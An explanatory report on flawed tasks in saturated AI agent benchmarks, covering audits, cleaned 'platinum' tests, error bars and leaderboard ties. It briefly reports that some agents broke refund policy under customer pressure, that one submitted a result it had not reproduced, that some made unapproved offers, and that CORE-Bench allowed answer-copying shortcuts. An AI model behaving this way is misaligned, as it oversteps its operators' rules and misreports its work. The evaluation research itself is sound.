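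Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use a simpler signal. If all the questions measure one ability, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too. They flag questions that break this pattern, and experts then review the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, out of nine, 84 percent of the flagged questions had real flaws. One was a grade-school math problem whose grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". No single signal found every flaw, and detection got worse when there were few models or the models were similar.

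### Why these patterns can't identify a shared blind spot

Suppose a question's answer key lists A, but every strong model answers B. Either the key is wrong or the models are all making the same mistake. The table of passes and failures is the same in both cases, so no analysis of it can distinguish them.

Land and Bikel found possible cases of this in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. Their method flagged six questions that they had assumed to be sound. Weaker models answered these almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on a plausible answer that differed from the experts'. The stronger models could be making the same mistake, since GPQA's wrong answers are meant to mislead, or the experts' answer could be wrong. Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review a question, not to change its answer.

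Tasks that every agent fails are even less informative. Suppose 20 agents all have an ability of 2 and attempt a sound task with a difficulty of 6. Each has a 1.8 percent chance of passing, so there is about a 70 percent chance that all of them fail, compared with 100 percent if the task were impossible. Seeing all 20 fail is therefore only weak evidence that the task is impossible, and the evidence is weaker still when the alternative is an even harder sound task. Before fitting their main statistical model, Land and Bikel drop questions on which every model gives the same answer.

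A flawed task can also look like an ordinary hard one. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a question that models from six companies answered correctly in 12 of 36 attempts. All 12 correct answers came from three companies' models, which happened to include a detail that the grader required but the question did not. Those models would appear more capable in a table of results.

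Ge and colleagues predict how hard a new coding task will be from its instruction, code, tests and reference solution. On SWE-bench Verified, their method ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 84 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a baseline that uses only each agent's average score. A task that is predicted to be easy but that every agent fails is worth inspecting. However, the method learns from recorded verdicts, which can be wrong, so it may also rate tasks with overly strict tests as difficult.

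### Auditing only the failures

Auditors usually begin with failures, since that is where a flawed task seems most unfair. Checking nothing else makes an agent look better than it is. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, 50 of its 100 failures are on broken tasks, and 20 of its passes are false:

| Step | Passes | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original result | 400 | 500 | 80.0% |
| Remove the 50 broken tasks | 400 | 450 | 88.9% |
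| Also count the 20 false passes as failures | 380 | 450 | 84.4% |

Checking only the failures raises the score by 8.9 points, and half of that gain disappears once someone checks the passes too.

Scores can rise after cleaning even if the auditor was wrong. Removing any 50 failures would raise this score to 88.9 percent, even if all 50 tasks were sound. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their auditor had flagged, average scores rose by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2. Those increases measure the flags' effect on scores, and only the comparisons with human judgments show whether the flags are correct.

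Several audits are more likely to uncover correct work that was rejected than mistakes that were accepted. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* and Kirgis and colleagues' log analysis both started from failures, and the review process for *FrontierPhysics* asks contributors to explain where GPT-6 Astra went wrong in three runs of their task.

A check of a small sample of passes can miss a substantial share of false ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports a check for false passes that sampled 25 of 748 graded units and found none, but notes that this result is consistent with a rate of up to about 13 percent. In the 500-task example, 13 percent of the 400 passes would be 52 false passes, so the corrected score could be anywhere from 77.3 to 88.9 percent. To rule out a false-pass share above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, an auditor would have to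 check about 300 randomly chosen passes and find no false ones.

Removing tasks that models pass undeservedly can lower scores. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched for tasks whose fixes had probably been in the models' training data. They first tested whether a model could complete distinctive pieces of a project's code, then checked whether the fix was still in the project when the model's training data ended. Removing these tasks lowered the ten leading submissions' success rates on medium-difficulty SWE-bench Verified tasks by more than 20 percent of their original values. The drop shrank to about 5 percent for models from 2025. The remaining tasks may differ from the removed ones in other ways, so memorization might not explain the whole drop.

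### When cleaning removes real failures

An auditor can also mistake a hard task for a broken one. When an agent fails few tasks, a few such mistakes can hide many of its real failures. Suppose an agent passes 475 of 500 tasks, and 15 of its 25 failures are on broken tasks while the other 10 are its own errors. Removing the 15 broken tasks gives the correct failure rate, 10 out of 485, or 2.1 percent. If the auditor also removes four of the 10 tasks the agent really failed, the rate falls to 6 out of 481, or 1.2 percent. For an agent with 200 real failures on the same 485 sound tasks, four such mistakes would change the rate only from 41.2 to 40.7 percent.

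Tasks that partly involve working out what someone wants are most at risk of being wrongly removed. For example, a reviewer might delete the τ-bench task with the keyboard and thermostat as unfair to the agent, and the benchmark would then miss a real long-tail failure.

Minor flaws raise the same problem on a larger scale. On SWE-bench Verified, the top agent in Wang and colleagues' comparison scored 79.2 percent. Removing the tasks with major flaws raised its score to 84.1 percent, and also removing those with minor flaws raised it to 90.8 percent. More than half of the increase came from removing tasks with only minor flaws, which the auditor defines as tasks a competent developer could solve with some effort. An operator who expects an agent to make that effort would want at least some of those failures to count.

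Statistical methods may also discard sound tasks because they test unusual skills. Truong and colleagues assume that one overall ability explains most results, and they acknowledge that sound questions can break this pattern if they require different skills. An agent's result on such a task may have little connection with its overall score, so the task could look faulty even when its grader is correct.

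Repairing a task avoids some of this loss. The Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers proposed changes to 22 tasks instead of dropping them. One task relied on a YouTube video that might become unavailable, so they put a copy of the video in the task's container. Agents still have to extract the moves from the video, but they can no longer fail because of a dead link.

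## When flawed tasks are removed, do the failures remain?

Several research teams have removed or repaired the flawed tasks in benchmarks where scores had leveled off, then counted the remaining failures. Usually about half or more of the recorded failures disappeared. Some real failures nearly always remained, often with a recognizable cause.

### Platinum benchmarks

In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues introduced the idea of a platinum benchmark, a test cleaned so carefully that a perfect score is possible and every wrong answer is a model error. To make platinum versions of samples from fifteen older tests, they gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model answered differently from the answer key. They corrected errors in the key and deleted questions that contradicted themselves, had several reasonable answers or left out necessary information.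 One deleted math problem starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty.

Cleaning removed most of the errors on some tests and hardly any on others:

| Test | Questions before | Questions after | Errors per model before | Errors per model after | Errors due to label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 164 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300 | 273 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
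| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 300 | 274 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 195 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Label noise caused more than half of the errors on eight of the 14 tests that allow this comparison. On five of the 15 cleaned tests, including GSM8K, SQuAD2.0 and Winograd, all 24 models made at least one error. On each of the other ten, at least one model made none. These results contradict Vendrow and colleagues' statement that most of the cleaned tests had no perfect model. No model was perfect on all 15.

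Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. In one problem, a school has to take 4,422 students on a trip in buses with six seats each. That is exactly 737 buses, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet said it couldn't use a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738. Vendrow and colleagues generated similar problems and found that the model made this mistake 20 percent of the time when the correct answer was a prime number. On a noisy test, a developer could easily have dismissed such an error as a bad label.

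The method can't find a wrong answer key if every model gives the same wrong answer, so some false passes may remain. The corrections seem accurate, though. A separate group of experts had relabeled 100 of the same questions, and the two sets of labels agreed on 99.

### Elementary questions for the models of 2026

Those scores are for models available in January 2025. The closest evidence for late 2026 comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a photo that have no steam rising from them.

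The prompts come in families of four, an original and three variations. The team kept a family only if at least three of four people solved the original. It then audited the 251 families that passed this check and removed 115, nearly half, because of ambiguous prompts, wrong answers, grading problems or variations that changed the task.

The best models still failed some of what was left:

| Model | Correct on one attempt | All four prompts in a family correct, four times each |
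|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Most of these failures appear to be real. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the wrong answers of all 18 models and judged only 3 percent of them correct or defensible. The share could be higher for the best model. Three percent of the wrong answers is about 170, or about nine per model if they were spread evenly. Nine would be about an eighth of GPT-6.2 Astra's roughly 72 failures.

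About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. In other cases, the model gave the standard answer to a well-known riddle even though a key detail was different.

The team kept a prompt only if at least one earlier model had failed it, so these scores reflect performance on known weaknesses, not how often current models fail at elementary questions in general. Individual raters working without tools got 90.8 percent of the original prompts right. They were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models often failed at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. A supervisor who checks only the work that looks hard to a person would therefore miss many of the model's mistakes.

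### Physics and medical calculations

Cleaning made a much bigger difference to harder tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks. On four of them, they checked all 250 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed 143 of these failures to the question or its answer key, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model. One grader had rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key gave √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

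The physicists excluded 86 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by experts, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. It still failed 21 percent of its attempts on the remaining questions, even though the physicists had found only eight questions that it failed every time because of its own errors.

The two results are compatible because most of the remaining failures were intermittent. The model solved 91.4 percent of the retained questions at least once in four attempts, and about 60 percent of its failed attempts were on questions it solved on another attempt. The physicists had reviewed only questions the model always failed, so undiscovered flaws may also explain some of the intermittent failures.

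Choosing questions this way also favors GPT-5.6-Sol, since the audit removed flawed questions that had hurt that model in particular. GPT-5.6-Sol led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points before the audit and by 3 points afterward.

Several of the persistent failures had little to do with physics. One question asked for the sum of three factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals instead.

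*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of medical calculation questions, also found a mixture of causes. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 140 of 198 questions that a weaker model had got wrong. The audit attributed 29 of the remaining 58 errors to the model and 19 to the answer key or grader, and left 10 undecided. At least half of the remaining errors were therefore probably real.

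### τ-bench without its flawed airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for agents. They calculated pass^5, the chance of passing a task five times out of five, for 13 models on the τ-bench airline tasks. The average was 20.8 percent on all 50 tasks and 40.0 percent on the 25 they considered sound. They say the full benchmark understates pass^5 by nearly 50 percent relative to the corrected figure.

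Pass^5 on the 25 removed tasks must have been about 1.6 percent for the average to rise that much. Those tasks accounted for roughly 62 percent of the cases in which a model failed to pass a task five times in a row. The other 38 percent were on tasks that Kirgis and colleagues checked and found sound. Some of the 13 models were old, including GPT-4 Turbo from 2024, so the best agents would have done better than the 40 percent average.

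Reading the runs on the sound tasks revealed a real weakness in some agents, which broke company policy when a customer pressured them. In 13 of these tasks, the simulated customer was instructed to apply such pressure, and some agents gave in by granting a refund, credit or upgrade they shouldn't have. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their cleaned pass^5 scores were similar, so a company comparing only those scores would have missed the difference.

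The cleaned score also depends on who decides which tasks are flawed. Kirgis and colleagues' list and the earlier one by Cuadron and colleagues shared only 20 tasks, and the two teams disagreed about nine of the benchmark's 50 tasks, or 18 percent. Two language models using the same instructions flagged more tasks than either team did, 35 and 33. An agent that failed only a few tasks could look nearly perfect or clearly unreliable, depending on which list the evaluator used.

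### Why confidence improved but consistency did not

Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on the full airline set with their results on the 26 tasks that Cuadron and colleagues hadn't listed as flawed. On the smaller set, every agent was more accurate, and the agents' stated confidence matched their results much better. Safety scores improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve.

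Wrong answer keys make a confident agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent says it is 90 percent sure of its work on each of 50 tasks, and it gets 90 percent right. If the keys for 24 tasks reject all correct work, the benchmark records about 23 passes, or 47 percent, and the agent appears overconfident by 43 percentage points. Removing the 24 flawed tasks eliminates the gap.

Measured consistency can fall when flawed tasks are removed, because a task the agent always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Suppose an agent passes each of the 26 sound tasks 80 percent of the time and always fails the 24 flawed ones. Its outcome-consistency score is 0.67 on the full set but 0.36 on the sound tasks, so the full-set score understates how much its results vary on sound tasks.

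Removing flawed tasks may not change an agent's robustness. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by dividing the agent's accuracy under altered conditions, such as reworded instructions, by its normal accuracy. A task that the agent fails either way lowers both accuracies in the same proportion, so removing it leaves the ratio unchanged.

On the 26 sound tasks, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. Outcome consistency was also low, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same research, attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their results vary more between runs.

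### A perfect score on 39 tasks

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's result using the paper's code and data. Its hardest version had 45 tasks. After an agent came close to a perfect score, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined records of the leading agents' runs. It found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong answers or impossible instructions, and 20 with shortcuts, where an agent could copy the answer from a file in the project without running the code.

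Unlike most audits, this one checked passes as well as failures. The revised benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new.

After the flawed tasks were removed, Claude Opus 4.6 with the CORE-Agent harness passed all 39 that remained. Five other combinations of model and settings passed 38, or 97.4 percent, although Nadgir and colleagues mention only four of them in their text.

But 39 tasks are too few to show that an agent almost never fails. The 95 percent confidence interval for the perfect score extends down to 91.0 percent. An agent with a true success rate of 95 percent would have about a one-in-seven chance of passing all 39 tasks, and the perfect score was the best of 20 results. Nadgir and colleagues also ran five other agents five more times each, and those agents passed 93 percent of the time on average.

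To find out why agents still failed, they classified all 56 failures from ten combinations of model and harness:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong measure or calculation | 18 |
| Ran out of time after repeated attempts at a fix | 14 |
| Gave up without an answer | 7 |
| Couldn't install the necessary software | 6 |
| Fell back on reading an image or searching the web | 5 |
| Ran out of time because a process was slow | 3 |
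| Rounded incorrectly | 2 |
| Gave the answer in the wrong format | 1 |

Even if the benchmark caused every failure in the last three rows, 50 failures would remain. All 39 tasks were also solvable, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every one with at least one of the harnesses tested.

Many of the failures depended on the harness. GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks with CORE-Agent but only two with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, at the same reasoning setting. Someone deploying the model could avoid most of those failures by switching harnesses.

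Some failures had more than one cause. In one run, GPT-5.4 found an empty data folder because the links to the files were broken. It searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, with the same harness, also found broken links on this task, but it repaired them and passed. The broken links were a fault in the test environment, but submitting a number that the agent hadn't reproduced was a real and worrying failure.

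The agents' stated confidence was also a poor guide to their results. They passed 93 percent of the repeated runs, but their average stated confidence was 32 percent, and none did better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. Because these agents were so underconfident, wrong answer keys would make their stated confidence look more accurate by lowering the recorded pass rate toward it, which is the opposite of the effect seen on τ-bench.

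### Repairing tasks in Terminal-Bench

In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine had depended on outside software or websites that later changed. Eight had allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. In one, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL database query, but the tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect.

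Most agents tested scored higher on the new version. The largest gain was 12.1 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code. If that figure is in percentage points and the agent's results on the other 61 tasks stayed the same, its pass rate on the repaired tasks rose by about 38 points.

On the tasks with too little time or computing power, a correct solution could finish on one run and be cut off on the next, so repeated runs would have made a capable agent look unreliable.

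Each task in version 2.1 has now been passed by at least one agent, so none is impossible. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent in June, which means it failed an average of about 11 tasks per run. Some of those failures could still come from graders that reject unusual solutions or from limits that are too tight. Many of the repairs began with reports from users, who have more reason to complain about correct work that fails than about poor work that passes. False passes may therefore be more common among the remaining flaws.

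### How much of the failure rate did cleaning explain?

Three of these cases provide enough detail to estimate how many recorded failures cleaning removed:

| Test | Tasks before and after | Score before and after | Recorded failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K sample, average of 24 models | 300 → 274 | 96.6% → 98.1% | 48% |
| Humanity's Last Exam physics, GPT-5.6-Sol | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 77% |
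| τ-bench airline, average pass^5 of 13 models | 50 → 25 | 20.8% → 40.0% | 62% |

For stronger models, the percentages in the last column would usually be higher. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of how well models identify a word's intended meaning, fits this pattern. Leading language models gained ten points from successive corrections to the answer key, while older, weaker systems gained barely one point from the correction whose effect the study could measure separately.

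Cleaning a benchmark does most to explain a low score when many tasks always fail, as on the physics and airline tests. It also makes real failures easier to spot, such as the rounding error in GSM8K, the refunds granted under pressure and the number taken from the wrong experiment. CORE-Bench's best agent has no recorded failures left to study, but the benchmark has too few tasks to rule out a failure rate of several percent.

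These comparisons don't show whether an agent would have passed repaired versions of the removed tasks, because those tasks may have been harder than the rest. Terminal-Bench's repairs are more informative on this question because agents attempted the corrected versions of the same tasks.

### Should saturated benchmarks be retired or kept?

Developers usually respond to high scores by moving to a harder test, as OpenAI did when it stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. Ansari and colleagues also favor harder tests, but want experts to check them properly. They argue that the leading models now solve most well-posed physics problems with definite answers, so even cleaned benchmarks of such problems have little left to measure. When they gave similar models several open research problems in theoretical physics, the models fully solved none of them. A test built from such open problems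 would show differences that the old tests can't.

Another reason to retire an old test is that expert time is limited. Even with dozens of physicists, Ansari and colleagues had the expertise to review only 56 of the 70 challenges in one benchmark. Experts who repair questions that models can already answer have less time to write new ones. Old public tests also tend to leak into training data, and correcting the answer key doesn't fix that.

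Vendrow and colleagues object that this habit leaves reliability untested. If everyone abandons a benchmark once models score 95 percent, developers have no reason to fix the remaining failures, and nobody learns how many were model errors rather than flawed tasks. The researchers would keep using a cleaned benchmark until models stop failing it.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that some flaws become visible only when agents are good enough to run into them. Weak agents didn't get far enough in CORE-Bench to find the shortcuts or to produce correct answers that the grader rejected. A thorough audit therefore becomes possible at saturation, and retiring the benchmark then wastes that opportunity. A saturated benchmark can also reveal differences between agents other than accuracy. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.4's best score at about 60 percent lower cost.

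The two sides mostly want benchmarks for different purposes, similar to those of the capability tests and regression tests that Anthropic distinguishes. A cleaned old test won't show a developer which model is most capable, but it can help a company estimate how often an agent will fail at routine work. Replacing it with a harder, less thoroughly checked test makes that estimate worse.

However, a benchmark needs continued maintenance for as long as it is used. Nadgir and colleagues also built a companion set of reproduction tasks from other fields, such as physics and engineering. Their first round of cleaning left 24 tasks. When they tested more agents and read the failed runs, they found errors in six of those tasks, or a quarter of the set. They removed five and regraded the other.

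## How small a difference can a benchmark detect?

Even a benchmark with no flawed tasks gives only an estimate of an agent's success rate, because its tasks are a sample of the jobs the agent might face. Another sample of equal quality would have produced a slightly different score.

### The margin of error on a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool. If an agent passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

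SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true success rate should be within 1.96 standard errors of the score about 95 percent of the time. For a score of 95 percent on 500 tasks, that margin is ±1.9 points. The true failure rate could be from 3.1 to 6.9 percent, so a company giving the agent 1,000 similar jobs a day could see between 31 and 69 failures a day.

As scores rise, the margin of error shrinks more slowly than the failure rate. At 99 percent on 500 tasks, the margin is ±0.9 points, so the failure rate lies between 0.1 and 1.9 percent, a range whose upper end is more than ten times its lower end.

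With so few failures, the formula becomes unreliable. An agent that passes 88 of 89 tasks gets a range of 96.7 to 101.1 percent, and an agent that passes all of them gets a margin of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions across all levels of ability and found that these 95 percent ranges contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100 percent. For 88 out of 89, the Wilson interval is 93.9 to 99.8 percent.

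All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects, so an agent that misunderstands one project's conventions could fail several tasks for the same reason. If that doubled the standard error, 500 tasks would give only as much precision as 125 independent ones.

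### What a perfect score rules out

When an agent has no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate. An agent with failure rate f passes n independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this probability to 5 percent and solving for f gives approximately 3/n. An agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in n tasks more than 95 percent of the time.

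| Independent tasks | Margin at a score of 95% | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 89 (Terminal-Bench) | ±4.5 points | 3.4% |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | ±1.9 points | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | ±0.8 points | 0.1% |

A perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would therefore support a claim of 99 percent reliability on similar tasks, but not 99.9 percent. METR's figure of about 300 tasks for measuring 99 percent reliability agrees with the same rule.

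Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it can make an effect that nobody has observed look more common than it is. The same caution applies to benchmarks, because 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. An agent that fails once in a million jobs would still get a limit of 3.4 percent after 89 tasks with no failures.

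*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. For benchmarks, the equivalent question is what share of bad results the grader misses. We estimated earlier that this share was 39 percent for a leading agent on SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, the limit for 500 tasks would rise from 0.6 to about 1 percent.

A single grading error can also change the result noticeably. If the grader wrongly marks one correct result as a failure in 500 tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.6 to about 0.95 percent. With one failure allowed, claiming 99.9 percent reliability would take about 4,700 tasks instead of 3,000.

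### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

Running the same tasks again is easier than writing new ones, but it removes only part of the uncertainty. Scores vary for two reasons. An agent's chance of success differs from task to task, which is between-task variance (σ_b²), and its result on the same task can change from run to run, which is within-task variance (σ_w²). With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the average score is

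Var = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

More runs shrink only the second term. The two agents in the earlier example both have a 90 percent pass rate, but the first always fails the same tenth of tasks, while the second has a 10 percent chance of failing each task. After one run of 500 tasks, the margin is ±2.6 points for both. After 20 runs, it is ±0.6 for the second agent but still ±2.6 for the first, because the first agent's results are the same in every run.

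The rule of three has the same limitation. If an agent passes 50 tasks 60 times each, its 3,000 successes with no failures are good evidence that it rarely fails those 50 tasks. But it could still fail every time on up to 6 percent (3/50) of other tasks of the same kind.

Running the same tasks more times can add little precision to a benchmark score. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 5 attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each and passed 66.5 percent of the runs. It passed 241 tasks every time and failed 106 every time, so about two thirds of the tasks always gave the same result. The 95 percent interval, calculated by resampling whole tasks, is 62.8 to 70.2 percent, or about ±3.7 points. With one run per task, it would have been about ±4.1 points. The 9,633 extra runs improved the precision of the score about as much as adding 115 new tasks, each run once, would have.

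Treating all 10,140 runs as independent would give a margin of ±0.9 points, which is far too narrow. Miller warns against pooling runs this way.

The benefit of repeated runs depends on the agent and the tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of research and tool use. Differences between questions accounted for 77 percent of the variance for GPT-5 on the easiest level, but only 30 percent for GPT-4o on the hardest. Compared with a single run per question, unlimited runs would reduce the standard error by about 12 percent for GPT-5 and 45 percent for GPT-4o. For a fixed total number of runs, the formula always gives a smaller standard error with more tasks and fewer runs of each, until the supply of tasks runs out.

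Evaluators sometimes report the variation between runs as if it were the whole margin of error. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested 12 combinations of model, harness and settings on SWE-bench Verified, ten times each. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so an apparent improvement of 2 or 3 points between two single runs may be chance. For one combination, which averaged 63.5 percent, the standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points. Allowing for the choice of tasks as well gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, twice as large.

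Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, doesn't solve this. Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation at temperature zero, partly because of how the computers running the model do their calculations. Miller adds that a lower temperature can turn a task the agent passes half the time into one it always passes or always fails. The variation then moves from within tasks to between them, where repeating the tasks can't reduce it.

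Measuring consistency still requires repeated runs. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of office work, ran 94 tasks three times each. Its best agent, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 84.0 percent of them at least once but only 50.0 percent all three times. In 16 of the 32 tasks with mixed results, a failing run did something the task prohibited, such as making an unapproved offer to an advertiser. A single run would have missed many of these failures. But with only 94 tasks, the 50 percent figure has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points.

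A handful of runs per task also shows only roughly which tasks are difficult. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that measured pass rates differ between tasks partly by chance. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of passing any task on each run, and runs each task five times, it will pass about 59 percent of the tasks every time and fail the others at least once. The tasks it failed would look harder, though all the tasks are equally hard for this agent.

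### Comparing two agents

Comparisons between agents can be more precise than the scores themselves, because both agents attempt the same tasks. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard tasks, both scores fall and much of the effect cancels out. The remaining noise is often mostly variation between runs, so averaging several runs helps much more than it does for a single agent's score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, an analyst who compares two models' separate scores from single runs can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing the models question by question and averaging many runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

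Public leaderboards usually have one run per agent. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 30 agents on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard using McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. If two agents are equally good, each should pass about half of these tasks. Neighbours in the ranking typically had different results on 61 tasks. One agent would have to pass at least 39 of the 61, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 percentage points, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The median lead was one task, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

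Most tasks don't help distinguish the top agents. The top ten all passed the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, leaving 164 that can distinguish any of them. Removing tasks that everyone passes or fails spreads the scores out but adds no information. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 on the 209 tasks that still separated the top 20, the spread grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still none of the 29 pairs differed significantly. Separating a typical pair near the top would take about 26,000 new tasks if those tasks divided the agents as the old ones did. Far fewer would be enough if the new tasks consistently favored the better agent.

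Agents scoring above 95 percent disagree on fewer tasks, so a smaller lead can be significant, but the largest possible lead is smaller too. Suppose one agent has a success rate of 99 percent and another 99.9 percent. On 500 tasks, the first should fail about five and the second none or one. If the first fails five and the second passes everything, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0625, which is not significant. A significant lead has to be at least six tasks, or 1.2 percentage points. A single run of 500 tasks can therefore miss a tenfold difference in failure rate, even with perfect grading. By a standard calculation, about 1,000 tasks would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

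### Tiers at the top of the leaderboards

In a study published in November 2026, Dong and colleagues re-scored runs from eight agent benchmarks. For three leaderboards, they replaced individual ranks with tiers, which are groups of agents whose differences are too small for the benchmark to detect. Working down the ranking, they started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader.

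That leader has the best score out of many, so luck may explain part of its lead, and comparing every other agent with it would produce too many false differences. To prevent this, the test considers all pairs of agents at once:

1. For each pair, it divides the average difference in their results by the standard error of that difference.
2. It shuffles the agents' results within each task many times. This keeps the difficulty of the tasks but removes any real difference between the agents. Each time, it records the largest value for any pair.
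3. A pair counts as different only if its real value is larger than 95 percent of those recorded maximums. The test then sets such pairs aside and repeats the comparison for the rest.

This keeps the chance of creating even one false tier at about 5 percent.

In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. By September 2026, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed a single tier, and those on OSWorld-Verified formed two. On all three leaderboards, no agent differed significantly from the one ranked next to it.

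The test separated ten real SWE-bench Verified entries, spaced 5.7 points apart, into ten tiers, and it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 6.3 points. It put the top ten entries, where the largest gap between neighbours was 1.4 points, in a single tier. Those ten agents may still differ in ability. When Dong and colleagues resampled the tasks, the top ten split into two tiers 59 percent of the time.

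Wrong verdicts add to this uncertainty. The stricter tests by Yu and colleagues reject 17.7 percent of the median agent's passing patches, and this share varies between agents by about 2 points more than chance would explain. Neighbouring scores typically differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

Correcting the verdicts shrinks the first tier among the top 30 agents from 23 agents to five, so better tests help identify the leaders. But the 18 agents that drop out are still almost impossible to rank, because only one of the 153 possible pairs among them differs significantly.

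The correction also reverses the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that originally had different scores. When Dong and colleagues instead deleted the same share of each agent's passes at random, about eight pairs reversed as well. The original order of neighbours was therefore mostly noise, and the reversals don't show that the old tests favoured the wrong agents. Yu and colleagues reported that their tests changed the ranks of all 30 agents, but many of those changes may also reflect noise.

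Rankings are much more stable when agents differ widely. Terminal-Bench's repairs raised most scores, but *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the order of 19 agents stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. A flawed benchmark can therefore distinguish strong agents from weak ones even when it can't show which of the top two is better.

### Passing by a little or a lot

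When developers replace a benchmark because its top scores are tied, new results are no longer comparable with old ones. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards (the reports companies publish with their flagship models) from seven companies. Only about a third of the agent results in a card used the same benchmark, version, set of tasks and harness as the results for the company's previous flagship.

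They argue that many ties come from the scoring rather than the tasks. A pass/fail grader gives no extra credit for beating the reference solution, so a program slightly faster than required gets the same score as one ten times faster.

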